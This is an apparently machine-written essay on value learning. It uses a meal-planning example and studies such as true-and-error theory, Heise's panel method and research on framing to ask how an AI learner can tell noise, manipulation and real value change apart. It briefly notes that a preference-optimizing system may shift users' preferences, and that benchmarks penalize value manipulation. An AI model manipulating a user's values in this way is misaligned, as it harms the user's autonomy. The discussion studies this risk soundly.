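# Noise, manipulation and legitimate revision: what stability a value learner needs

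## What a value target is, and how it can seem to change

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research. It aims to build systems that work out what people care about from evidence such as their choices, their answers to questions and the reasons they offer, so that no programmer has to write those values down in advance. A *value learner* is a system that does this for a person or a group and then acts on the result. A film recommender and a chatbot trained on people's ratings of its replies are modest examples. The *value target* is the set of values the learner ought to act on.

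People's answers can change for several reasons. They may make a mistake, or answer differently because the question was worded differently. Someone may have manipulated them. Or they may have learned something and changed their minds for good reasons, in which case the target has changed and the learner should follow it. The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, so the learner or its designer needs some way to tell them apart.

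### Answers are evidence

Value learners mostly rely on the assumption that people tend to choose what they value, with some error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find this assumption in two methods that infer values from choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for the goal that best explains observed behavior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs and a program fits a numerical score to the comparisons.

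*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people weigh what happens to others, reports that a model can infer the values behind a choice in fine detail and with well-calibrated uncertainty. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) showed people several episodes of an agent's behavior and asked what the agent preferred. Neither their answers nor the paper's model followed the rule that whatever an agent picks most often is what it values most. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) uses the reasons participants write down for their choices as further evidence of their values.

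Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a preference as only an ordering of two options, which people construct, often on the spot, from reasons and richer concepts such as health or honesty. A stated preference can therefore change while the values behind it stay the same.

### Mara says 7

Suppose Mara uses an assistant to plan her meals. It asks her how much weight, from 0 to 10, it should give to animal suffering compared with taste, price and health. She has always said 4, but one day she says 7. Here are four possible explanations.

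- (a) She was getting off a bus and her thumb landed on the wrong number. This is *noise*: random variation in answers that reflects no change in the values behind them.
- (b) The assistant used to ask about "animal welfare" and now asks about "meals that made an animal suffer". If the two questions really come to the same thing, this is a *framing effect*, a difference in judgment produced by describing the same thing in another way.
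- (c) A campaign has worked out that Mara is prone to guilt and feeds her a stream of videos chosen to exploit it. This is *manipulation*: influence on someone's attitudes that is neither honest persuasion by reasons nor plain coercion (philosophers dispute the exact definition).
- (d) Mara had assumed that fish feel nothing, and she comes across evidence that they feel pain. This is the candidate for *legitimate revision*, a change in a person's values that came about in an acceptable way and should therefore move the value target.

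The evidence in (d) is real. *A Kettle of Fish*, a review of research on fish sentience, found six cases in which researchers had tested for pain. Five were positive, in common carp, rainbow trout and goldfish. Some researchers still doubt that fish feel pain. *Stunning methods in aquaculture slaughter and their implications for fish welfare* describes what happens when a farm lifts conscious fish out of the water. Of trout that had just exercised to exhaustion, 88% were alive twelve hours later if they had stayed in the water, compared with 62% after thirty seconds in air and 28% after a minute. The review also cites an analysis of seven lines of evidence, which concluded that fish probably suffer intensely when air exposure begins. For someone who cares about animal suffering, this is clearly a relevant reason.

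In (d), though, Mara may care about suffering exactly as much as she ever did, and have changed only her view of which animals suffer. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses this kind of structure. People value some things intrinsically, for their own sake, and others instrumentally, for what they lead to, and an observer who knows the intrinsic value and the facts can often work out the instrumental one. Avoiding fish would then be a new instrumental value that follows from an old intrinsic one. The target in Mara's case is the weight that the assistant should use in planning, and a new fact about fish can change that weight even if her intrinsic values have not changed. Even if a person's real values never change and only their applications do, the assistant would still see a 4 turn into a 7 and have to decide whether to plan different meals.

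### What the mistakes cost

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, offer a simple model of an assistant that keeps a running picture *M* of its user's values *V* and updates it at every step:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,M_t + \lambda V_t$$

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1, and a high λ means the assistant trusts the latest evidence. Their assistant sees *V* directly, but Mara's sees only her answers, so here her latest answer replaces *V*, and *M* starts at 4.

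With λ = 0.9, the slip on the bus moves the assistant's picture from 4 to 6.7 in one step. Mara gets days of menus she never asked for, until her next answer brings the picture back to about 4.3. Because the learner treats noise as revision, the next accident moves the picture away again.

With λ = 0.1 the slip does little harm, because the picture moves only to 4.3. But suppose Mara has read about the fish and means her 7. Even after she has answered 7 ten times in a row, counting the first, the picture has moved only to about 5.95, leaving about a third of the original gap. With λ = 0 it never moves. A learner that treats revision as noise keeps acting on values the user no longer holds. It may also hold the user back, since in the model of Tomašev and colleagues the assistant's picture pulls the user's own values toward it. Their analysis and simulations point to *lock-in*, in which people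 stay stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances, as a risk of alignment that does not adapt.

Treating manipulation as revision does a different kind of harm, because it rewards the manipulator. If the videos move Mara to 7 and the assistant shops accordingly, the campaign has worked and has good reason to make more videos. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises a similar worry about systems that take their values from free text. People often write down political slogans, and whoever controls the framing can capture a system that cannot tell a slogan from the value behind it. The learner itself can also be the manipulator. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system optimizing for a person's current preferences may shift them.

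No setting of λ helps with this. A slow learner ignores the slip on the bus because slips don't repeat, but the videos come every evening, and a running average can't distinguish a sustained campaign from an honest change of mind. Updating slowly protects against accidents but leaves the estimate out of date, and it gives almost no protection against a patient manipulator. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* accordingly argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones.

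### Why the same answer every time is the wrong thing to ask for

A person's answer can stay constant without reflecting what they value. Mara might say 4 on the bus, at home, with either wording and after any number of videos, and 4 might still not be what she thinks.

But a dogmatist would pass that test. She says 4 both before and after she reads about the fish, because nothing she could read would change her answer. Someone whom a cult had brainwashed into saying 7 would pass too, probably with a better score than most people. A constant answer shows that something keeps it fixed, but that could equally be a considered conviction, a closed mind or conditioning.

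Survey research has a milder version of the same problem. Anthis (2017), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, reported that 47% of US adults with an opinion supported a ban on slaughterhouses. The result was surprising, given how few Americans are vegetarian, but it replicated. Two later waves gave 44.8% and 49.1%, an independent team got much the same result, and Anthis and Ladak (2026), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025*, list further waves up to 2025. Yet 97% of the 2017 respondents also agreed that eating meat is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* illustrates the problem with a researcher who measures intelligence by hair length and gets highly repeatable but worthless results.

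Something similar happens when the respondent is a machine. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model that its developers trained to argue moral questions decisively. The model learned to give steady verdicts when the material came in a different order, but its judgment did not otherwise improve. It sided with the narrator, whichever party to a dispute was narrating, almost as often after training (44.0%) as before (45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem somewhat more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). Putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt, without any training, made it even steadier under reordering and less inclined to side with the narrator, but raised its acceptance of the user's framing to 29%. A value learner studies a person's answers rather than a model's verdicts, but there too, steadiness under one irrelevant change is poor evidence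 of steadiness under another.

### Invariance and responsiveness

A value learner therefore needs both steadiness under changes that should not matter and openness to changes that should. Here *c* stands for the conditions under which Mara gives her evidence: the wording of the question, how rushed she is, what she has watched, and what she knows. *V(c)* is the set of values the learner infers from what she says and does under *c*.

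**Invariance.** If *c* and *c′* differ only in irrelevant respects, then *V(c) = V(c′)*.

**Responsiveness.** If *c* and *c′* differ in a relevant reason, then *V(c)* must be free to differ from *V(c′)*.

Both parts concern the inferred values. Mara's answers can vary by any amount, provided the learner corrects for the variation, and with limited data the equality can hold only to within estimation error. The responsiveness condition is worded "free to differ" rather than "must differ" because a relevant reason sometimes leaves the values unchanged (Mara might already have half believed the claim about the fish). But there must be some reason that would in fact change *V*, or the dogmatist would technically satisfy the condition.

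A learner that simply copies people's answers fails responsiveness with the dogmatist and invariance with the cult member. It fails invariance because it infers different values for her than it would have if the cult had never found her, even though no relevant reason distinguishes the two cases.

The invariance requirement is nearly empty until we define "differ only in irrelevant respects". Call that relation ~. If ~ holds between every pair of conditions, *V* must be constant and the learner is a dogmatist. If ~ holds only between a condition and itself, invariance rules nothing out, and the learner may change its target with every click. The interesting cases lie between these extremes, and the formalism doesn't determine which one to choose. It does add one constraint, because equality is transitive. If we count each of twenty small rewordings as irrelevant, *V* must be the same for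 the first wording and the last, even though those two may be quite different questions.

Equivalent descriptions of the same options should presumably get the same evaluation, but a change in wording can also change what is being described. Britton and Norwood (2022), in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, put the slaughterhouse question to 2,354 people. About half saw "I support a ban on slaughterhouses", and the rest saw the same sentence with "and will stop eating meat" added. The longer version drew less agreement, while the order of the questions made only a small difference. One could read the extra words as a reminder of what a ban would involve, or as a request for a personal pledge, which a person might refuse while still favoring the ban. The two sentences aren't equivalent on either reading, so a learner constrained to *V(c) = V(c′)* here would lose information.

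Researchers who test for invariance have to decide by hand which inputs count as equivalent under ~. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 1,000 short moral cases, first clean and then cluttered with emotional stories, stray details or old chat logs, and asked for the morally relevant features each time. The lists often changed in length, but their content stayed similar. Clean and cluttered versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on a similarity scale where unrelated cases averaged about 0.61. The method is attractive because the scoring doesn't require judging whether an answer is morally good. But the team had already made a moral judgment when it decided which additions were irrelevant and had two experts check a sample of them. Kilov and colleagues also concede that invariance is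 necessary but not sufficient, because a model that gave the same boilerplate list for every case would score perfectly.

Other researchers choose differently which changes to treat as irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) averages over paraphrases and answer orders, in effect treating them as irrelevant, and then studies changes known to sway human judgment, such as how emotionally vivid a case is or how closely the people in it are related. Whether kinship is a relevant reason or a distraction is an ethical question that testing can't settle.

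Or suppose that Mara's assistant volunteers an argument about fish, and she thinks it over and comes to agree. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which scores assistants on how well they support human agency, deducts points for value manipulation when an assistant uses unsolicited counterarguments to steer a user away from a stated value. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with chatbots can disempower people, does not count a change as value distortion if the user reflected on the machine's view, integrated it and feels that the result is authentically theirs. The two rubrics don't strictly contradict each other, because the first grades the assistant's conduct and the second grades what happened to the user. But they suggest opposite answers for a learner that has to decide whether to move from 4 to 7. Much of the disagreement about unstable values is disagreement about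 how to define ~.

### Changes that fit no single kind

Noise, manipulation, legitimate revision and framing effects do not cover every way a value can seem to change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition among the ways preferences change. If the only fishmonger in town closes and Mara gradually stops wanting fish, she has adapted to what is available, and it is not clear that she had a reason or that anybody wronged her. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add hunger, stage of life and the effect of one's own past choices, since people often come to like an option better because they picked it. If Mara answers 2 whenever she is hungry, her answers are not random, and averaging them will not help if the assistant always asks just before dinner. Kanwal and Tran also stress that asking a question can help to create the preference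 it was supposed to measure. In that case, the person may have had no earlier value to misreport.

Real changes often have several causes, too. Rethink Priorities asked 700 Americans about the slaughterhouse ban, adding a definition of the word and an argument on each side. Support was 20.4%, and 7.9% among those who also had to explain their answer (the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap). A larger survey that asked for explanations found 15.7%. All of these are far below the 39–43% that earlier surveys had found once people without an opinion were included. Perhaps the arguments persuaded people, the definition cleared up a misunderstanding, or having to justify their answers made them think. The respondents also came from a different pool. The drop could be part revision, part framing and part sampling, and we cannot tell from the totals how much each contributed.

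Mara's videos could be just as mixed. Suppose one shows real footage of fish suffocating on a deck, and the campaign picked it because it knew she would be alone and feeling guilty that evening. The footage is still evidence, but the campaign manipulated her by targeting her at that moment. If she goes from 4 to 7, the right target may well be somewhere in between, about where the same footage would have taken her on an ordinary afternoon. She didn't watch it on an ordinary afternoon, so the assistant has no record of how she would have responded.

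## Noise: telling random error from a real change of mind

Of the four explanations for Mara's 7, the slip on the bus is the easiest to investigate, because the assistant can ask her again. But one more answer doesn't settle much. If she says 4 the next day, the 7 may have been a slip, or she may have meant it and gone back to her old view overnight, or she may still think 7 and have slipped this time.

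Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, distinguish a true change of preference from an error, though the observer sees only a different answer in both cases. People truly change a preference when they change how they evaluate, weigh or combine the information in front of them. They make an error when they misread the question, forget part of it, add things up wrongly or press the wrong button.

This happens a lot in the kind of data a value learner might use. In the two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants decided which patient should get the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, and on controversial cases they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average. They changed their answers more often on cases they found difficult and took longer to decide. If those percentages measure how often two answers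 to the same question disagree, they could come from people who never changed their minds but erred 5–10% of the time, or from people who never erred but sometimes changed their minds. The link with difficulty doesn't separate these explanations, since hard cases probably cause both more errors and more changes of mind. Each question came up only once per session, so nobody can compare two answers from the same sitting.

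### Asking twice in one sitting

That comparison is the basis of *true-and-error theory*, which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum and several co-authors developed for choices between gambles. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) set out the version for a single person in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*. The experimenter asks each question twice in a short session, with many other questions in between, and repeats the session later. People presumably don't change their minds about a pair of gambles during a short session, so the theory counts any reversal within a session as an error. It allows the true preference to change between sessions.

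The same reasoning works for any question with two possible answers. Say the assistant offers Mara a trout dinner or a lentil dinner, and she picks the one she doesn't really prefer with probability *e*. Her two answers within a session differ when exactly one of them is an error:

$$P(\text{reversal within a session}) = e(1-e) + (1-e)e = 2e(1-e)$$

With *e* = 0.10, this comes to 18%. In practice, the experimenter observes the reversals and solves for *e*.

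Now suppose that answers from different sessions disagree 26% of the time. If the true preference stayed the same, they would disagree 18% of the time, as before. If it reversed, they disagree when both answers are correct or both are errors, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the true preference reversed. Then

$$0.26 = 0.18(1-c) + 0.82c, \qquad c = \frac{0.26-0.18}{0.82-0.18} = 12.5\%$$

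Across many users, *c* is the share of people who changed their minds. For Mara alone, *c* is the share of session pairs in which she changed her mind between the first session and the second.

In this example, 26 out of 100 comparisons between sessions show a different answer, but only about 10 of those 26 involve a real change. The rest are errors, so a learner that moved its target every time the answer changed would be wrong about six times in ten. Using both answers from each session helps a lot. If Mara picks trout twice in the first session and lentils twice in the second, then with the same numbers, the probability of a real change is about 85%.

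Correcting for error can also change whose preferences seem to break a rule. Birnbaum and Bahra describe two hypothetical people who each complete twenty sessions, with two questions per session that test a rule of rational choice. Jane breaks the rule in 13 of her 40 answers. She contradicts herself in nine sessions, which puts her error rate at about 0.34. At that rate, errors alone would make her break the rule twice in about two sessions. She does so in two, so her true preferences may never break the rule. Joe breaks it 12 times but contradicts himself in four sessions, which puts his error rate at 0.11. Errors alone should almost never make him break the rule twice in one session, but he does so in four sessions. On the best estimate, Joe truly prefers the rule-breaking option in about a quarter of the sessions.

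### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate is constant, below one half, and the same whichever dinner Mara prefers. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, acknowledges that practice or fatigue could change the error rate during a study, but notes that researchers can test for this by fitting a more general model.

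The simple model also predicts that, within a session, switching from trout to lentils should be as common as switching from lentils to trout. Birnbaum and Bahra's imaginary Jake doesn't fit this prediction, because he switches in one direction in fourteen sessions and in the other in two. In total he switches in sixteen sessions out of twenty, which is more than any error rate below one half should produce.

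Other failures would go unnoticed. Mara might remember her first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. If this cut her reversals within a session from 18% to 10%, the two kinds of switch could still be equally common, but the formula would give *c* = 20%, and the assistant would mistake some of her errors for changes of mind. If one of the questions in between made her reconsider fish, the assistant would instead mistake a real change for error. If she misread the same word in the same way every time, her answer would count as her true preference under the theory.

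Sampling error also makes the 12.5% estimate of *c* quite rough, even when all the assumptions hold. With 200 pairs of answers, the standard error on the within-session reversal rate is nearly three percentage points. If that rate were 16% or 20% instead of 18%, *c* would be about 15% or 10%, respectively.

### Preferences that drift

True-and-error theory lets preferences change between sessions but doesn't describe how. Birnbaum and Wan add a *Markov process*, in which a person's true preference in the next session depends only on their true preference in the current one. In one of their examples, a person gives a certain weight to probabilities when choosing between gambles. From one session to the next, this weight usually stays the same, sometimes moves to a neighboring value, and never jumps from one end of the range to the other.

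The addition matters because different kinds of change produce different patterns of disagreement over time. Suppose Mara's true preference has a 12.5% chance of reversing between consecutive sessions, in either direction, and her error rate is still 0.10. Her answers will disagree 26% of the time when given one session apart, 32% when two sessions apart and 40% when four sessions apart, and the rate will approach 50% as the gap grows. If all the variation came from error, the rate would be 18% for every gap. If she formed her preference from scratch in each session, the rate would be higher than 18% but would also be the same for every gap.

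People's choices seem to drift over time. Birnbaum and Wan report a reanalysis of an experiment in which 18 people chose repeatedly between the same gambles. Seventeen of them reversed fewer choices between repetitions that were close in time than between those further apart, and the pattern was statistically significant for nine. They also describe a participant in another study who, by the end of the first day, was answering all 60 questions in perfect agreement with a fixed ranking of the gambles. A week later, after several more sessions, the same person gave the opposite answer to all 60. Random error can't plausibly explain that reversal, but it need not be a change of values, since the participant may just have adopted a different shortcut for choosing between gambles.

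A running average like the one in Tomašev and colleagues' model would miss much of this. One of Birnbaum's invented participants chooses the first option in both presentations for eight sessions, then the second option in both presentations for twelve. On average, this person chooses the second option 60% of the time, but so could someone who wavered from question to question throughout.

Birnbaum and Wan simulated five sets of answers using quite different processes, chosen so that the average choices were nearly identical. Averages could not distinguish the sets, but analyzing which answers occurred together recovered the error rates and preferences behind the four sets that came from drifting or changing preferences. They also simulated people who changed their minds within a session, which violates the theory's main assumption, and the model's poor fit revealed the violation in all six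 cases. But each simulated person completed 10,000 sessions. The misfit shrinks in proportion to the number of sessions, so with fifty sessions the mildest of the six violations would have gone undetected.

### Is there a true preference behind the answers?

By contrast, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, whose experiment supplied the 18 participants, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who thought that inconsistent choices might reflect real fluctuation in how people evaluate the options, and that preference "should be defined in a probabilistic fashion". Their statistical test pools a person's repeated answers to a question and treats them as independent draws with a fixed probability. Birnbaum objected that people whose preferences drift violate this assumption, and that the averages can then support the wrong conclusion about those preferences.

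Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, defended the pooling. They ran an established test of independence 540 times on data from the same experiment, and it rejected independence in about 3% of cases, no more than chance would produce. They objected that the false-alarm rates of Birnbaum's tests were unknown. They also found that no participant failed those tests on all three sets of gambles mixed together in the experiment, although a person who drifts on one set should presumably drift on the others.

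The complaint about false alarms looks minor. In Cha and colleagues' own simulations, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate had rates between 4.2% and 6.4%. The failure to replicate is more serious, but the results also give some evidence of drift. On each set of gambles, each of Birnbaum's tests flagged four to six of the 18 participants, when chance alone would flag about one. Some participants were flagged on two of the sets and others on only one, which suggests that the drift is real but small, or that the tests are too weak to detect it reliably in twenty repetitions.

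Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, tested the narrower question of whether a person's choice affects their next one. He gave 204 people the same twelve pairs of lotteries twice, fifty questions apart. He arranged the question before each pair so that most people would have just made a risky choice one time and a safe choice the other. The preceding choice had no detectable effect. This supports treating a given person's neighboring answers as independent, at least for simple lotteries shown one at a time. It provides little evidence about drift over days or weeks, because Wilcox tested only the effect of the choice immediately before.

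None of these experiments can show whether Mara has a single true preference within a session. If she always prefers trout but errs 10% of the time, she reverses herself within 18% of sessions. She also does so in 18% of sessions if she never errs but her taste varies and she prefers trout nine times out of ten. Birnbaum and Wan had the same problem with their fifth simulated data set, which they generated by independent random draws. A model with one fixed preference and an error rate of about 0.35 fitted it well, and so did a mixture of preferences. The assistant should act differently in Mara's two cases, because in the first she wants trout every night and in the second she would sometimes like lentils. Calling reversals within a session "error" is an assumption that reversal rates alone can't confirm.

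### Three waves of a survey

True-and-error theory needs several questions per session and preferably many sessions, which is more than most surveys can include. In 1969, Heise proposed a method that needs only one question, such as Mara's 0-to-10 rating, that many people answer on three occasions, or *waves*. It separates *reliability*, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, from *stability*, the correlation between people's true scores at two times.

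Error weakens the correlation between any two waves by the same amount, however far apart they are. Real change accumulates, so it weakens the correlation between waves 1 and 3 more than the correlation between neighboring waves. If reliability is ρ in every wave and *s* stands for stability, the three observed correlations are

$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}s_{23}$$

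and simple division gives

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad s_{12} = \frac{r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

If *r*₁₂ = *r*₂₃ = 0.56 and *r*₁₃ = 0.448, reliability is 0.56 × 0.56 / 0.448 = 0.70, and stability from wave 1 to wave 2 is 0.448 / 0.56 = 0.80. Someone with only the first two waves might take 0.56 as the reliability and attribute every discrepancy to noise. If that were right, *r*₁₃ would also be 0.56. It would be about 0.31 if there were no noise at all.

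The method assumes that errors in different waves are unrelated, and that each new change in a person's true score is unrelated to earlier changes. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, show how wrong the estimates can be when the second assumption fails. They fitted the four-wave version of the model to the number of articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years, according to a citation index. The model fitted extremely well, but it implied a reliability of about 0.64 and a stability of about 0.95. These estimates made no sense, because they meant that the index's counting errors made up over a third of the variation, while the chemists' relative output hardly changed from one year to the next.

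So Hargens and colleagues obtained a second count for one of the years from a different index and tried another model, in which each chemist has a fairly stable propensity to publish and luck raises or lowers their output afresh each year. This model put the reliability of the counts at about 0.94 and the stability of true output at about 0.64, almost the reverse of the first result. But a third model, in which the two indexes made strongly correlated mistakes, fitted the same data exactly as well and again gave a reliability of 0.64. Hargens and colleagues preferred the second model because of what they knew about indexes and chemists, not because of the data.

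People's values could easily work the same way. Mara may have a lasting level of concern for animals, with her feelings from day to day varying around it. Her rating might accurately report how she feels today and still be a poor guide to her lasting concern, so the reliability of her answers depends on which of the two the assistant is trying to measure.

According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999), the estimates can also vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low, and even minor departures from the assumed process of change can bias them badly. In the example above, an *r*₁₃ of 0.50 instead of 0.448 would lower the reliability to 0.63 and raise the stability to 0.89. With 200 respondents, that difference in *r*₁₃ is within one standard error.

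### Answers that repeat for the wrong reasons

Even if the assistant knows exactly how often people err and how often they truly change their minds, it still won't know which changes to follow.

Birnbaum and Bahra's main experiment illustrates that a repeatable answer need not be a good one. They offered 102 students a draw from one of two urns, each holding 100 tickets. The first urn had 90 tickets worth $96, five worth $14 and five worth $12. The second had 85 worth $96, five worth $90 and ten worth $12. The first urn is better for anyone who wants money, because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any amount and a better chance of reaching some. Yet on this choice and a similar one, the typical student picked the worse urn 69% of the time. Even after correcting for random error, most of the students reliably preferred the worse urn. This result doesn't show whether they would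 call the choice a mistake themselves.

A framing effect can be just as repeatable. If the assistant always asks about "meals that made an animal suffer", Mara may give the same answer every time. Her consistency within and between sessions will then count as evidence of a true preference, even if another wording would have produced a different answer just as consistently.

The same goes for a value that someone has implanted. Like a running average, these methods can't distinguish a successful campaign from an honest change of mind. Heise's method might not detect the campaign at all, because it uses correlations, which depend only on where people stand relative to one another. A campaign that raised every user's rating by three points would leave the reliability at 0.70 and the stability at 0.80.

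## Framing: when a new description should make no difference

Suppose Mara says 4 whenever the assistant asks about "animal welfare" and 7 whenever it asks about "meals that made an animal suffer". Asking again won't help, because neither answer is a slip. The assistant has to work out whether the two questions call for the same answer. If they do, at least one of her answers is wrong, but if they don't, both could be right.

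### The disease problem

The standard example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who published it in 1981. A disease is about to break out, and experts expect it to kill 600 people. Some participants choose between two programs for fighting it:

- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: a 1/3 chance that all 600 people will be saved, and a 2/3 chance that nobody will.

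Other participants choose between these two:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: a 1/3 chance that nobody will die, and a 2/3 chance that all 600 people will.

If 200 of the 600 survive, the other 400 die, so A and C appear to be the same program, and so do B and D. But participants tend to choose the sure thing (A over B) when the problem mentions lives saved, and the gamble (D over C) when it mentions deaths. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which each person answered slightly modified versions of both problems. Among those who passed a comprehension check, 71% chose the sure thing when the wording was about lives saved, and 55% when it was about deaths. About a fifth of the participants showed the framing effect in their own pair of answers.

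Tversky and Kahneman argued that this pattern is irrational because it violates *description invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should receive the same evaluation. The programs differ only in how many people live and with what probability, and both wordings give the same numbers. So if A is better than B by someone's own standards, C must be better than D, and a person who would pick A and D would pick the worse program in one of the two choices. An observer can know this without knowing which program is worse. That would be very useful to a value learner, which could detect a user's mistake before learning what the user values.

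The argument applies to everyone except people who care only about the average number saved. Both programs save 200 people on average, so these people are indifferent, and neither choice is a mistake under either wording. Everyone else prefers one program because of their attitude to risk.

Inconsistent choices can also do harm when combined, as Kahneman and Tversky showed in 1984. In a small example with the same structure as theirs, someone takes a sure $24 over a 25% chance of $100, and then takes a 75% chance of losing $100 over a sure loss of $75. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $24 and a 75% chance of losing $76. The two rejected options would have given a 25% chance of gaining $25 and a 75% chance of losing $75, which is better by a dollar whatever happens. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this is an error, though they doubt that such matched pairs of choices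 come up much outside the laboratory. An assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions on Mara's behalf might run into them more often than she would.

### What counts as the same thing

Description invariance applies only to equivalent descriptions. In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) works out what "equivalent" must mean for people who don't know everything.

She starts with an agent who is perfectly rational and knows everything. This agent evaluates any object the same way under every description. For example, the agent knows that "Cicero" and "Tully" are two names for one Roman orator, so can't rate Cicero's speeches above Tully's.

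A history student may not know that Cicero and Tully are the same man. He admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline, finds many of Tully's legal defenses dull, and rates Cicero as the better speaker. His attitudes are coherent despite his ignorance, so Fisher considers an exception for people who don't know that the two descriptions refer to the same thing.

That exception is too generous. Suppose a customer tries on several dresses, and a personal shopper asks her to rate how well each one fits. The last dress is yellow and, unknown to her, made by Givenchy, a brand she knows to be prestigious. If she would rate its fit higher when the shopper calls it "the Givenchy one" than when he calls it "the yellow one", she has no excuse. She doesn't know that both descriptions refer to the same dress, but she has just tried it on, and she learns nothing more about the fit from the brand.

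The student differs from the customer in what he believes. He thinks two orators gave different speeches, which would justify different ratings if it were true. Fisher therefore allows different evaluations only if the person doesn't know that the descriptions refer to the same object, thinks they may refer to objects with different properties, and would be justified in giving different evaluations to objects that differed in those ways.

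Two descriptions that look equivalent may mean different things to the person reading them. People rate a basketball player more highly when they read that he "made 40% of his shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". Some readers may take "made 40%" to mean at least 40%, and "missed 60%" to mean at least 60%. For them, a player who "made 40%" is at least as good as one who "missed 60%" and could be better, so it makes sense to rate him more highly. Fisher therefore applies the principle to the descriptions as the person interprets them at the time. She adds that someone may interpret a sentence differently when it appears next to its counterpart, and that the later interpretation doesn't automatically overrule the earlier one.

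The usual answers to the disease problem are also defensible on this reading, because A may be better than C if A saves at least 200 people and C lets at least 400 die. Some evidence supports this explanation. Mandel found a link between "at least" readings and framing effects, and Kühberger found that the effect disappeared when the sure option mentioned both the 200 people saved and the 400 not saved. But Simmons and Nelson found that the effect persists when the wording is precise, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that similar effects occur with gambles for money, where "at least" is a strained reading. Interpretation therefore probably explains only part of the effect.

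Fisher's last refinement concerns what counts as part of the object being evaluated. Even if everyone understands that the player made exactly 40% of his shots, the word "made" may suggest that 40% is good compared with other players' rates. If a performance includes how it compares with others, the two wordings may describe different performances, and the exception already covers them. If it consists only of the shots, the wordings describe the same performance in different contexts, and a listener who sensibly responded to the suggestion would violate the principle. Fisher doesn't choose between these views. She adds a parallel exception for context, so that people may also evaluate the object differently when they don't know that the context is the same, think it may differ, and would be justified in responding to the difference.

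This makes it hard to show that anyone has violated the principle. Mara might think that "animal welfare" is about how animals live, and that "meals that made an animal suffer" is also about how they die. She would then have two objects in mind, like the student. Checking this requires knowing what she took each question to mean, and another user might take the same questions differently. A designer therefore can't define the relation ~ in the invariance condition with a fixed list of equivalent sentences.

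### What the choice of words reveals

McKenzie and colleagues argue that description invariance depends on assuming that the wording carries no relevant information and that rational preferences are complete. They think both assumptions are often false.

A four-ounce measuring cup has two ounces of water in it. It is half full if and only if it is half empty, so the two descriptions are logically equivalent. But speakers are more likely to say "half empty" if the cup used to be full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore guess that the cup used to be full, even though that isn't part of what either description means. *Information leakage* is what a listener can learn from a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions.

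Listeners pick up on what a description implies about a cup's earlier state. In an experiment that Sher and McKenzie published in 2006, participants sat in front of one full and one empty cup. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one into the other, and then to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. By then, both cups held the same amount. Participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full than participants asked for a half-full cup.

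Wording can also reveal what the speaker thinks of the thing described. In an apparent framing effect reported by Duchon and colleagues in 1989, people playing research supervisors gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie later asked other participants to describe a team's record to a manager, after reading that its members were either remarkably impressive or remarkably unimpressive. Participants were more likely to mention successes when they had read that the team was impressive. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some evidence that the speaker thinks well of the team.

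To see how much the wording can matter, suppose that strong and weak teams are equally common, and that speakers mention successes for 80% of strong teams but only 50% of weak ones. By Bayes' rule, the listener should conclude

$$P(\text{strong}\mid\text{successes}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8+0.5} \approx 62\%, \qquad P(\text{strong}\mid\text{failures}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2+0.5} \approx 29\%$$

Both listeners know that 30 projects succeeded and 20 failed, and it would be a mistake for them to reach the same estimate.

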